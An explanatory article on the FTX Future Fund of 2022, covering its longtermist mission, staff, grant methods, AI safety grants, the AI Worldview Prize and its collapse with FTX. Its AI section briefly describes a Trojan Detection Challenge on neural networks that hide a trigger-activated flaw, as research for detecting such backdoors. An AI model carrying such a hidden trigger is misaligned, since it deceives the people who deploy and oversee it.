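# The FTX Future Fund: Sam Bankman-Fried's longtermist grant fund of 2022

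## What the Future Fund was and what it announced in February 2022

The Future Fund made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency companies. Its areas of interest included artificial intelligence, pandemics, economic growth and the governance of outer space. It opened on 28 February 2022 and planned to give out at least $100 million that year. It ended on 10 November 2022, when its staff resigned as FTX was collapsing.

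### Effective altruism and the FTX fortune

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and many of its first members gave mainly to charities that fight poverty and disease in poor countries. Over the next decade, a growing share of members turned to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

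The main argument for longtermism is that, if humanity survives, future people will probably far outnumber those alive now, so a small cut in the chance of extinction could do more good than a large improvement in present lives. Bankman-Fried made a version of this argument when the fund launched, tweeting that billions of people are alive today and that trillions could live great lives if this generation leaves a better world behind (Blockworks, *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*). A common objection is that nobody can foresee what a donation will do thousands of years from now. Longtermists often respond by working on dangers that could arrive within decades and do permanent damage, above all engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

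Some effective altruists choose highly paid work to donate much of what they earn, a practice called earning to give. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, suggested the idea to Bankman-Fried in 2012, when he was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund*, wrote that Bankman-Fried set out at age 20 to make as much money as he could and give all of it away. He first worked as a trader at Jane Street, a New York firm. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies, and in 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored them. When the fund launched, he was 29, and Blockworks put his wealth at $22.5 billion.

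### The team and the Foundation

Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, was a philosopher with years of grantmaking experience. According to *Nick Beckstead*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can while a graduate student at Rutgers University. Members of that group pledge part of their income to charity, and Beckstead pledged half of his after-tax income until retirement to organisations fighting global poverty. His 2013 dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, became an early text of longtermism. He then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of longtermist work, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. At Open Philanthropy he oversaw much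 of the research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. He left for the FTX Foundation in November 2021.

The other three members of the launch team were MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. MacAskill had co-founded Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Aschenbrenner had graduated from Columbia University the year before, and as a student had written a paper on economic growth and the risk of extinction. He had also won a grant from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's programme for promising people, and Cowen called him "a driving force" behind the fund in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund*. Ramakrishnan was a philosopher and legal scholar. Avital Balwit, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had joined by June, and the EA Forum entry on the fund lists all five as the people who ran it. The launch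 team of four had to give away at least $100 million in ten months, or $25 million each, which helps to explain why the fund wanted other people to find many of the grants.

The FTX Foundation also supported animal welfare, climate projects and other causes through programmes called FTX Community and FTX Climate. Future Fund grants could come from several legal entities. Beckstead told one applicant that the payer might be FTX Foundation Inc, a board member's donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends gifts), or another entity if the funding was an investment. This puzzled university administrators. In the comments under the Future Fund (2022) announcement, staff at two University of California campuses asked for basic facts about the Foundation, and a commenter from a third, Irvine, reported that the campus could not confirm the Foundation's US tax-exempt status.

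### What the team promised to spend

The team's announcement set a minimum of $100 million for 2022 and said the total could be far higher if enough excellent projects turned up. It added, "In principle, we'd be able to deploy up to $1B this year."

Both numbers applied only to 2022, and the team named no sum for later years. The first was a nonbinding spending plan. The second was the most the team thought it could spend. Press reports soon blurred this distinction. Blockworks correctly gave the $100 million floor in its headline, but wrote below it that the exchange "plans to invest up to $1 billion this year".

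Even the minimum was a large increase on earlier giving. Blockworks reported that FTX had until then set aside a little over $18 million for charity, about half from users' contributions and half from fees. Bankman-Fried had given $50 million the year before. The maximum was about 4 per cent of his estimated wealth, and CryptoPotato noted that it was two and a half times what FTX had just raised from investors.

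The team named Bankman-Fried as the Foundation's main donor and credited "major contributions" to Caroline Ellison, co-chief executive of Alameda Research; Gary Wang, co-founder and chief technology officer of FTX; and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. It did not say how much any of the four had given.

### The areas of interest

The fund had ten areas of interest. At its launch it published a list of 38 projects that it wanted someone to start, and it offered $5,000 for every new idea good enough to join the list. It received close to 1,000 entries within about a week, roughly twice what the team expected. *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) named six winners, which the fund planned to add to its website, often in modified form. It also named honourable mentions, which earned $1,000 each but were not added to the site. Beckstead was a little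 surprised that no entry deserved more than the basic prize, and that the team already knew most of the ideas it liked. The examples below come from both the launch list and the competition.

The announcement asked for work on "the safe development of artificial intelligence", and the launch list also included AI ethics. Three of the six winning ideas concerned AI. Elizabeth Barnes proposed a company that would supply AI researchers with careful human judgements, for example on whether a critique of an argument is any good, or how to break a hard question into easier ones. Most methods for alignment, meaning getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, need such data, and some research teams were managing their own contractors because existing suppliers fell short. Barnes also argued that if good human data became easier to buy, AI companies might improve their products by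 aligning them better instead of just using more computing power. Marc-Everin Carauleanu suggested an organisation to build datasets for alignment research. This was so close to Barnes's idea that Beckstead expected to list only one of them or a mixture. Mark Xu asked for detailed, realistic stories of how the present might turn into a world with advanced AI.

The Future Fund's team did not put numbers on its worries about AI until September 2022, when it offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. It gave a 20 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would exist by 2043, and a 60 per cent chance that it would by 2100. If such a system arrived by 2070, the team estimated a 15 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of its potential.

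The area of biological risk and recovery from catastrophe covered natural and engineered pandemics and ways to rebuild after a disaster. The Future Fund (2022) printed one of its launch ideas in full as a model for competitors. The idea was an early detection centre that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and sequence all the genetic material in them. Existing systems looked almost entirely for known pathogens, while this one could detect an unknown pathogen before it had spread widely. A winning entry by Mackenzie Arnold called for research and advocacy for rules that would allow countermeasures whose risks are small compared with the threat, because drug regulators apply much the same criteria in a catastrophe as in normal times.

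Epistemic institutions are the bodies and practices a society uses to find out what is true. One honourable mention was a proposal for free online encyclopedias for every academic subject, written and regularly updated by experts and modelled on the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

The vaguest heading, "Values and reflective processes", covered how people form and revise their moral views. One honourable mention under it was a proposal for an organisation that would draft laws and corporate charters to protect the interests of digital minds, should any AI systems turn out to be sentient.

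For economic growth, Rory Fenton suggested a worldwide campaign against lead paint, which by his figures 60 per cent of countries still permitted. Lead lowers children's intelligence, and Fenton put the cost to Africa at $130 billion a year. His idea also received an honourable mention.

Great power relations covered the risk of war or reckless competition between the strongest states. Unofficial talks between former officials of rival governments are a typical project in this field. Space governance covered the rules for using, and perhaps one day settling, outer space. Work on it usually starts with legal research, because the main treaty, from 1967, leaves much unsettled about who may own what a company mines on the Moon.

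Effective altruism was itself one of the fund's areas of interest, so the fund would pay to enlarge the movement it came from. One competition winner proposed a service to translate the movement's main texts, nearly all of which were in English. But Beckstead wrote after the competition that he was most excited by concrete projects that did more than promote effective altruism or longtermism.

In the category "empowering exceptional people", the team looked for ways to find talented people and free them to do important work. Gavin Taylor won with a plan for a virtual institute for independent researchers, who often lack mentors, help managing grants and access to paywalled journals.

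The last area, "research that can help us improve", covered the fund's own methods and those of its peers. A proposal to evaluate past grants, including the Future Fund's, earned an honourable mention. Its author wrote that funders in the movement gave over $100 million a year to longtermist causes and spent very little of it on checking how earlier grants had turned out.

### "Bold and decisive tests"

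The areas were deliberately broad. The fund had no specialist programme officers, because the team did not yet know how many good projects each area would yield and wanted to experiment before specialising. Its primary goal for 2022 was to learn how to give money away on a large scale, or, in the announcement's words, to "perform bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models".

A funding model here means a method of finding grants. The team began with an open call for applications and budgets for outside grantmakers, and planned large prizes for later in the year. It also considered recruiting founders for projects it wanted to exist, and said this could become its main focus. A test was decisive if its result would change what the team did next. The team would continue or expand methods that worked, and if a bold attempt failed, it would have a strong reason to try something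 entirely different. If methods that relied on outsiders failed, the staff would probably take more of the initiative themselves. The announcement gave no measure of success, so the decisiveness of a result would depend a good deal on the team's later judgement.

The team was most interested in "massively scalable" projects, meaning ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. CryptoPotato noted that the fund gave technology start-ups as an example. The application form asked how much money a project could use each year at its largest. The fund backed companies as well as charities and set no upper limit on requests. It also told applicants that a project that would probably fail could still be worth proposing if success would bring a large enough benefit. Venture capitalists commonly reason this way, because they expect a few great successes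 to pay for many losses. The approach also suits a donor with more money than good projects to fund, as the team expected it might have. It is harder to apply in philanthropy because there is no share price to show which projects succeeded.

### Early questions

Readers of the EA Forum asked early on what the new fund would add. Keith Wynroe had the impression that Open Philanthropy already had more money for these causes than projects to spend it on. Beckstead agreed that the two funders' work was "highly continuous" and their worldviews very similar. He hoped the new methods would lead to projects that would not have happened otherwise.

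A forum user, JackM, asked why economic growth was on the list. Effective altruists had generally preferred more targeted ways to improve the far future, such as reducing a specific risk of extinction or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Growth raises living standards, but it may also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Beckstead answered that the team had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology, but also thought the growth projects were good from a longtermist point of view. He added that the areas were not listed in order of priority and that the team disagreed about what the order should be. He did not explain the case for growth, but Aschenbrenner's student paper contains one version of it: richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so faster growth could lower the total risk in the long run even if it raises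 the risk at first.

Another user asked why a mission to improve "humanity's long-term prospects" left out other sentient beings. Beckstead replied that the team definitely counted them as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter in their own right. The team wrote about humanity because it thought the course of human civilisation was the main thing it could influence for the benefit of both humans and non-humans. The Future Fund would pay for animal welfare work only if it saw a good case that this was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, and other animal grants would come from elsewhere in the Foundation.

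## How the fund chose and made its grants

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June 2022, three and a half months after its launch. The fund had already passed its $100 million minimum for the year, and the team expected to add about $25 million soon. These sums are commitments, some of them for "up to" a stated amount, and the team gave no total for money already paid.

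The fund chose its grants in three ways. Through regranting, it gave outside individuals budgets from which they recommended grants. It also held an open call to which anyone could apply, and its own staff found and chose projects to support.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Those of $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 11, worth $23 million |
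| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | about $380,000 | 14, worth $15 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 16, worth $71 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $500,000 | 41, worth $109 million |

The team put the open call at $26 million in its summary and $27 million further down. With either figure, the amounts for the three methods add up to slightly less than $132 million, probably because of rounding.

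The 41 largest grants accounted for 83 per cent of the money. Almost half of the grants, 119 in all, were for less than $50,000 each, and together they came to just $2 million.

### Who approved a grant

In the spring of 2022 some effective altruists worried that the movement was spending too freely, and a few had the impression that the Future Fund approved almost anything. Beckstead (2022) replied in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* by describing the usual steps. A staff member or regrantor recommended a grant, and a staff member checked it for red flags. The team used dedicated Slack channels to discuss any concerns, which were typically about legal risk, bad publicity, harm to the effective altruism community or interference with other funders' work. Technical experts read proposals when needed. Another staff member then had to endorse the grant before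 a separate final sign-off.

The team often consulted more than a dozen outside advisers, and Beckstead particularly thanked people at Open Philanthropy for their help.

A reader asked whether the team estimated the benefits of each grant in numbers. The reader argued that without published estimates, critics had to guess at the team's reasoning before they could dispute it. Beckstead answered that the team usually made rough calculations only when it disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area. For most decisions, he thought more about whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete the plans were and how quickly the budget could sensibly grow. He also kept in mind standard figures for the size of each existential risk, close to those in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

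### Regranting

Large funders miss good projects because they can know only a limited number of people. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's regranting program*, proposed to find more of these projects by giving budgets to independent, part-time grantmakers, or "regrantors". They started in February with 21 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars. In early April the fund expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors, lowered the smallest budgets to $100,000 and set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months. It also signed up more than 50 "grant recommenders" (more than 60, by another count in the June update). They had no budgets, but the staff gave their suggestions some deference.

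Regrantors had to find projects, deal with the recipients and judge the quality of the work themselves. The fund screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. It could refuse any grant, but it usually approved recommendations within 72 hours. It was less willing to support organisations that were already standard choices for effective altruist funders, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

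The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had seeded. This gave regrantors a reason to look for promising newcomers, but also to choose projects that the staff would like. The second incentive could work against the aim of covering the staff's blind spots. Regrantors whose grants impressed the team could also receive more money to give away.

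The team's best example of the value of speed was a grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm's expiring offer. Other regrants included $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, and $150,000 for a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had directed Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

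More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while some of the most active had used up their budgets and received new ones.

The team reported that it would not have known about most of the projects without the regrantors, but that it would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, without deferring much to anyone. Regrantors seem to have worked mainly as scouts for projects that the staff liked once they saw them. Only about a fifth of the money, or $6 million, depended on trusting a regrantor's judgement.

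The 80 per cent figure is also very weak evidence of what the staff thought of the small grants. The 11 largest regrants made up about three quarters of the value, and the 110 grants of under $50,000 made up only about 6 per cent. The staff could have had doubts about all 110 and still have approved of 80 per cent of the money.

Of its grantmaking methods, the team was most excited about regranting. Per dollar granted, it took less than half as much staff time as the open call, even including the one-off work of setting it up. That figure left out the time of the regrantors, who did much of the work that staff and advisers did in the open call. But the open call probably took more time from applicants, as one reader noted, so it is difficult to compare the two methods fairly.

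By 1 September, regrantors had committed over $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). That was about half of the money set aside, with a month of the trial left.

### The open call

The open call ran from 28 February to 21 March and drew over 1,700 applications. Two people reviewed each one, and at least two more experts read most of those the fund went on to support. It funded 69 applications, or 4 per cent.

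Initial reviewers scored applications out of 10. A score of at least 4 meant that funding was plausible. Of the 1,700 applications, 43 per cent scored this high, and the fund supported 9 per cent of these. A score of at least 6 meant that the application deserved fairly close consideration. Twenty per cent scored this high, and the fund supported 18 per cent of these. These percentages imply that roughly 61 of the 69 grants went to the 340 applications that scored at least 6, and only about eight went to the other 1,360.

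The fund said it aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days, and it decided on a large majority in roughly that time. About 12 per cent took longer, some much longer, because they were complex, late, expensive or in unfamiliar fields. Most applications had little to do with the fund's goals and were easy to reject. The borderline ones took up most of the team's time, and the whole process took about twice as long as the team had hoped.

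The team had hoped to attract people like technology founders who had read *The Precipice* but had never worked in the fund's areas of interest. However, most of the applications it liked came from effective altruists or people already working in those areas. Its call for "massively scalable" projects also led some applicants to ask for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once, when the team wanted projects that would start small and grow if they did well. Many other proposals were vague or stretched to fit one of the fund's areas.

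The open call drew more new and ambitious proposals from effective altruists than the team expected. It led to 16 biosecurity grants worth $12 million, including several to people the fund might not otherwise have considered, such as researchers working on better protective equipment. The team's list of project ideas also played a major role in a few projects, including Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of experts in many academic fields. Overall, the team judged that the open call had gone "somewhat worse than expected" but had still been a reasonable use of time and money. The team had no plans to repeat it in the next few months.

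The fund gave rejected applicants no explanation, which drew the most criticism in the comments under Beckstead's post. One commenter, who worked with project leaders in the movement, said that established organisations now had to explain to their own backers why the richest new funder had turned them down. Beckstead replied that giving detailed feedback to more than 1,600 applicants would noticeably reduce what the fund could do that year. He also feared that a few angry applicants would post badly worded comments on Twitter or threaten to sue. A former interviewer at TripleByte, a recruitment company, thought these fears were overblown. TripleByte had given every candidate feedback, mostly by ticking boxes that added prewritten paragraphs to an email, which took about 30 seconds per person. That seems a good answer to Beckstead's objection about the work involved, at least for applicants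 who came close. Beckstead was interested in the TripleByte model and said the team would return to the question before any further open call.

### Staff-led grants

Staff-led grants were the most conventional part of the fund's work and took more than half of its money. The team found 25 projects through its own contacts and committed about $73 million to them. It named five of the largest:

- $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, for its own grantmaking on nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research and other longtermist issues
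- about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups
- $10 million invested in HelixNano, for early trials of a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19
- $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, for scholarships and a summer programme for talented high school students
- $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and an office for effective altruist organisations

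Together these grants come to about $46 million. They were not exactly the five largest, because at least one other biosecurity grant must have been larger than Lightcone's. The fund made three staff-led biosecurity grants worth $18 million in total, and the two besides HelixNano's totaled about $8 million.

Staff-led grants made up most of the money the fund had committed by June, but the team did not regard them as a test of a new way of giving. Beckstead had done the same kind of work at Open Philanthropy. The team expected staff-led grantmaking to produce good grants, and expected that other funders would have made most of the best ones anyway. It thought both expectations had proved correct.

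### How decisive the tests were

Aschenbrenner and Beckstead had promised to "decisively test whether this kind of program works". In June the team listed the outcomes it had hoped for from regranting and the open call, and rated each one as better or worse than expected. This was unusually open for a funder, and some of the ratings were poor. But the team was judging its own programmes without targets set in advance, and after only a few months, when hardly any of the projects had results.

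The call's failure to attract new founders was a weak test of how many suitable ones existed, because they may have had too little time to apply or never seen the announcement. One reader of the Future Fund's update doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone outside effective altruism, perhaps with a full-time job, to work out a fundable idea. Another reader had connections to the movement and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, but did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

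The fund chose partly at random who took part in which version of its regranting programme. Beckstead said this made selection fairer and being left out less upsetting, and the team also wanted to try several versions. The fund could in principle have compared the grants made by people with budgets to those suggested by people who could only recommend, but its June update contained no such comparison.

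One reader suggested three ways to measure what the grants caused:

1. If the fund scored marginal projects, it could later compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should start out nearly alike, so a later difference would probably come from the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.
2. Economists also study courts that assign cases to judges at random, because this shows what difference a strict or lenient judge makes. The reader thought that the partly random choice of regrantors might allow something similar, for instance to find out whether people who like to give large sums make better grants.
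3. The fund could approve some grants at random.

The first idea would have needed a clearer cut-off than the open call's first scores provided, since the fund rejected most high-scoring applications. The comparison with judges is imperfect because courts assign cases at random, whereas regrantors found their own projects, so a difference in results might come from the people they knew. Random approval would give the clearest answer, but the fund would have to turn down some projects it thought worth supporting. All three methods would also require someone to assess both funded and unfunded projects several years later. Even then, a few dozen grants might be too few to learn much from if most of the benefit comes from rare successes, as the team expected.

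In June the team guessed that the regranting programme should continue in some form. It planned a more systematic review for October, but none seems to have appeared. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues resigned on 10 November, so the June assessment, written less than halfway through the trial, is the fullest available.

### Should regrantors be anonymous?

The fund did not publish the names of its regrantors. It let them fund people they knew if they disclosed conflicts of interest, because using personal contacts was part of the purpose of regranting.

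Several readers of the June update defended keeping regrantors' names secret. They argued that if the names were public, applicants would flood regrantors with requests and tailor proposals to their known tastes. One commenter imagined someone reading a regrantor's whole blog to design a project the regrantor could not resist. Known regrantors could also never be sure whether a new acquaintance was just after money. A former grantmaker had told the same commenter that flattery was one reason they left the job.

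The commenter also saw risks in secrecy, mainly favouritism and a lack of accountability, but thought them smaller. The open call had given people without connections another way to seek funding. After it closed, someone who did not know a regrantor had no obvious way to reach one. The commenter suggested that regrantors could post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached.

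The argument resumed in November 2026, when Young wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the freewheeling regranting of 2022 might be coming back. He had in mind new funding platforms such as Lightcone Commons, which planned to direct about $20 million in its first round and pays its evaluators 2 per cent of the sums they recommend. Young had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors in 2022, and at least one story of a regrantor who funded people they found attractive. Both reports are second-hand and lack names or details, but if the first is true, well-connected people knew who the regrantors were, and the secrecy mostly kept that information from outsiders. Austin Chen of Manifund, a grantmaking site, respected the reasons for the secrecy but said "maybe it didn't really work". He thought the fund's main errors were things it had failed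 to do.

Manifund started its own regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, and published their names, their grants and their reasons for each one. It grew out of Manifold Markets, a prediction market company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million through a regrantor. Manifund said at the time that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through regranting, but that was roughly the amount set aside. Manifund did not pay its regrantors at first, partly because Chen suspected that the way the Future Fund paid regrantors had created bad incentives.

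Readers could argue about one regrantor, who had a budget of $50,000, only because Manifund had published her name. An anonymous commenter objected that she was the girlfriend of Manifold's founder and had little experience. Chen replied that they were now married, that she worked on the site, and that both of them had budgets so that they could test it as users. He invited readers to judge her grants, but some still disliked the arrangement.

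Manifund has run the programme every year since, with a total budget of $5.2 million so far. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives as its main evidence for the model $143,000 in grants from 2023 that helped to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. By Manifund's calculation, its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget. That figure is based on how much a later funder was willing to give, which is only a rough guide to the value of the research. Manifund also chose the example with hindsight, while it was raising money for the next round.

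Joel Becker, one of the 2023 regrantors, was less sure about the theory behind the model. He had expected his advantage to come from an unusually large professional network, but wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he had been "pretty wrong" about this. Manifund still counts two of his grants among its best. One was $7,200 for Robert Long's research on AI consciousness, and the other was part of the first outside funding for ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology.

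## What the fund paid for in AI safety and how large it was among funders

Artificial intelligence was the Future Fund's most common cause but not its most expensive one. By mid-June 2022 it accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and investments (29 per cent), but only $20 million of the $132 million committed (15 per cent). The FTX Future Fund update gave this breakdown, in millions of dollars:

| Area | Grants | Total | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
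|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | 34 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Biological risk and recovery | 30 | 30 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 17 | 16 | under 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic growth | 9 | 7 | 5 | under 1 | 2 |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | 3 | 1 | under 1 | 2 |
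| Great power relations | 6 | 2 | under 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |
| Space governance | 7 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 |

Many of the AI grants were small. Regrantors gave more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety. They also paid people to build skills or change careers. Thomas Kwa, for example, received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing costs.

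But AI grants were no smaller than other grants made in the same way. AI made up 36 per cent of regrants and about 35 per cent of the money regranted, more than any other cause. The gap comes almost entirely from the 25 staff-led grants, which averaged nearly $3 million and included only one for AI. The low share therefore reflects the choices of the fund's own staff, whose priorities were quite different from the regrantors'. Perhaps the staff thought that Open Philanthropy already funded the established AI safety groups adequately, but they also gave about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy supported too.

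The $20 million probably understates what the fund did for the field. Lightcone's $2 million, for instance, helped fund LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place. The AI total also grew after June. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a newsletter article from the time of the bankruptcy, put the money earmarked for AI safety at $30 million.

### The main AI grants

The largest AI grant that the fund described was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit research group, for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Ought wanted to show that people could supervise an AI system by checking each step of its work instead of rewarding it for the final result. This might work even on tasks too hard for anyone to judge the result directly. Ought turned Elicit into a separate company in 2023, and researchers now use it to search and summarise scientific papers. Elicit has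 clearly succeeded as a product, but it is harder to tell how much it has helped with alignment.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million through the open call to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. The team cited his project as a notable example of alignment work it might not otherwise have considered. The grant made up almost a third of the open call's AI funding.

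The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, received $1.25 million. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that most of the money was still unspent when FTX failed and that other supporters were willing to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and later returned it, so the grant paid for very little research.

AI Impacts, a small research group, got up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people. It ran the new survey in the summer of 2022 and received 738 replies. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Campaigners and journalists more often quoted the finding that nearly half of those who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Only about one in six of the invited researchers replied, and people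 worried about AI may have been more willing to reply.

Two other grants went to projects led by people at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. One, of up to $490,000, funded the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students. The other, of $50,000, funded prizes for the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a neural network misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, and contestants had to work out which networks contained one. The organisers ran the contest again in 2023, using large language models.

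FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later counted $6.5 million in payments from FTX companies to the Center for AI Safety between May and September 2022. The two grants above total less than a tenth of that. It is unclear how much of the rest came from the Future Fund. The fund's June update does not name the recipient of its one staff-led AI grant, which was for $5 million.

### The AI Worldview Prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Its team thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus even more on AI, or on different parts of the problem. The answer would affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund also used the contest to test prizes as a way of giving money away.

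Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here meant AI that would transform the world about as much as cheap systems able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Entrants had to publish an analysis that moved one of three probabilities far enough:

| Question | Published figure | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
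| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The published figures were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its donors. He relied on a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, for the risk of catastrophe, though he thought Carlsmith's final estimate slightly low. He combined several rough models to estimate when AGI would arrive. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, made one of them. He started from how long ambitious research goals tend to take and estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, before considering any details of AI progress. Beckstead was extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need. He estimated that the yearly chance of AGI arriving would fall slowly over the century, to about half its starting level by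 2100. If it began at about 1 per cent and fell in a straight line, the chances would add up to roughly 20 per cent by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100, the figures he published.

An entrant who did not change the fund's probability estimates could still win $200,000 by writing the new standard reference on one of the questions, or the standard critique of the fund's position. The fund also promised at least $50,000 to each of the three most useful entries and $15,000 to each of three to ten more, though it might award fewer of these smaller prizes if someone won a large one.

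The fund judged the entries itself, and people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might not want to admit they were wrong. As a check, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. If the panel found that the fund had wrongly passed over an entrant for one of the largest prizes, that entrant would receive at least $200,000. There could be only one such award for each of the three questions. The team admitted that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions and described them as a "lay jury". It also accepted that the contest gave people a reason to hold views different from the fund's.

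Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, noted that some readers compared the contest to cranks' offers of a fortune to anyone who can disprove an absurd belief. In a passage collected in *Future Fund*, an archive of the blog's writing on the fund, he defended the contest by pointing to the outside judges, the guaranteed prizes and the tens of millions of dollars a year that the answer could redirect. That is a fair reply about the fund's sincerity, but the largest prizes still depended on changing the minds of a few people who had thought about the subject for years.

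The deadline was 23 December, six weeks after the team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy then took over the idea and accepted work posted since 23 September 2022, so that people who had already written an entry could still compete. It dropped the question about 2100 and the larger prizes, and planned to give $225,000 across six entries. This was close to the total for the Future Fund's guaranteed prizes, which would have come to at least $195,000 if nobody won a larger one. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 submissions.

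### How it compared with other funders

Open Philanthropy was much larger overall. It recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from about $400 million the year before, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Most of that went to global health and other causes outside longtermism. Over its whole history, about 30 per cent of its money had gone to longtermist work, and the same share of the 2022 total would be about $195 million. This estimate is rough, because its longtermist giving grew that year, but it suggests that the Future Fund committed about two thirds as much in three and a half months as Open Philanthropy, the largest longtermist funder, gave to longtermist work in a year.

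The gap was wider in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave the field roughly $46 million in 2023, though its yearly totals vary a lot because one grant can cover several years. The other two main funders were far smaller than the Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave AI safety at most about $23 million from 2019 to 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, which takes donations from the public and from larger funders, had given it about $6 million since 2017. The Future Fund had committed $20 million to AI by June, some of which it may never have paid. Even so, it had probably become the second-largest funder of AI safety within four months of opening.

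### Easy money

The new money quickly changed what people thought they could ask for. Alexander had run his own small grants programme just before the fund opened, and wrote of a "sudden influx of money" in a passage archived under *FTX Future Fund*. Several of his grantees later received much larger sums from the fund, and he thought drawing attention to them might have been the most important result of his programme. In one of his satirical stories about Bay Area parties, a guest is careful to explain that his funding does not come from Open Philanthropy or the Future Fund.

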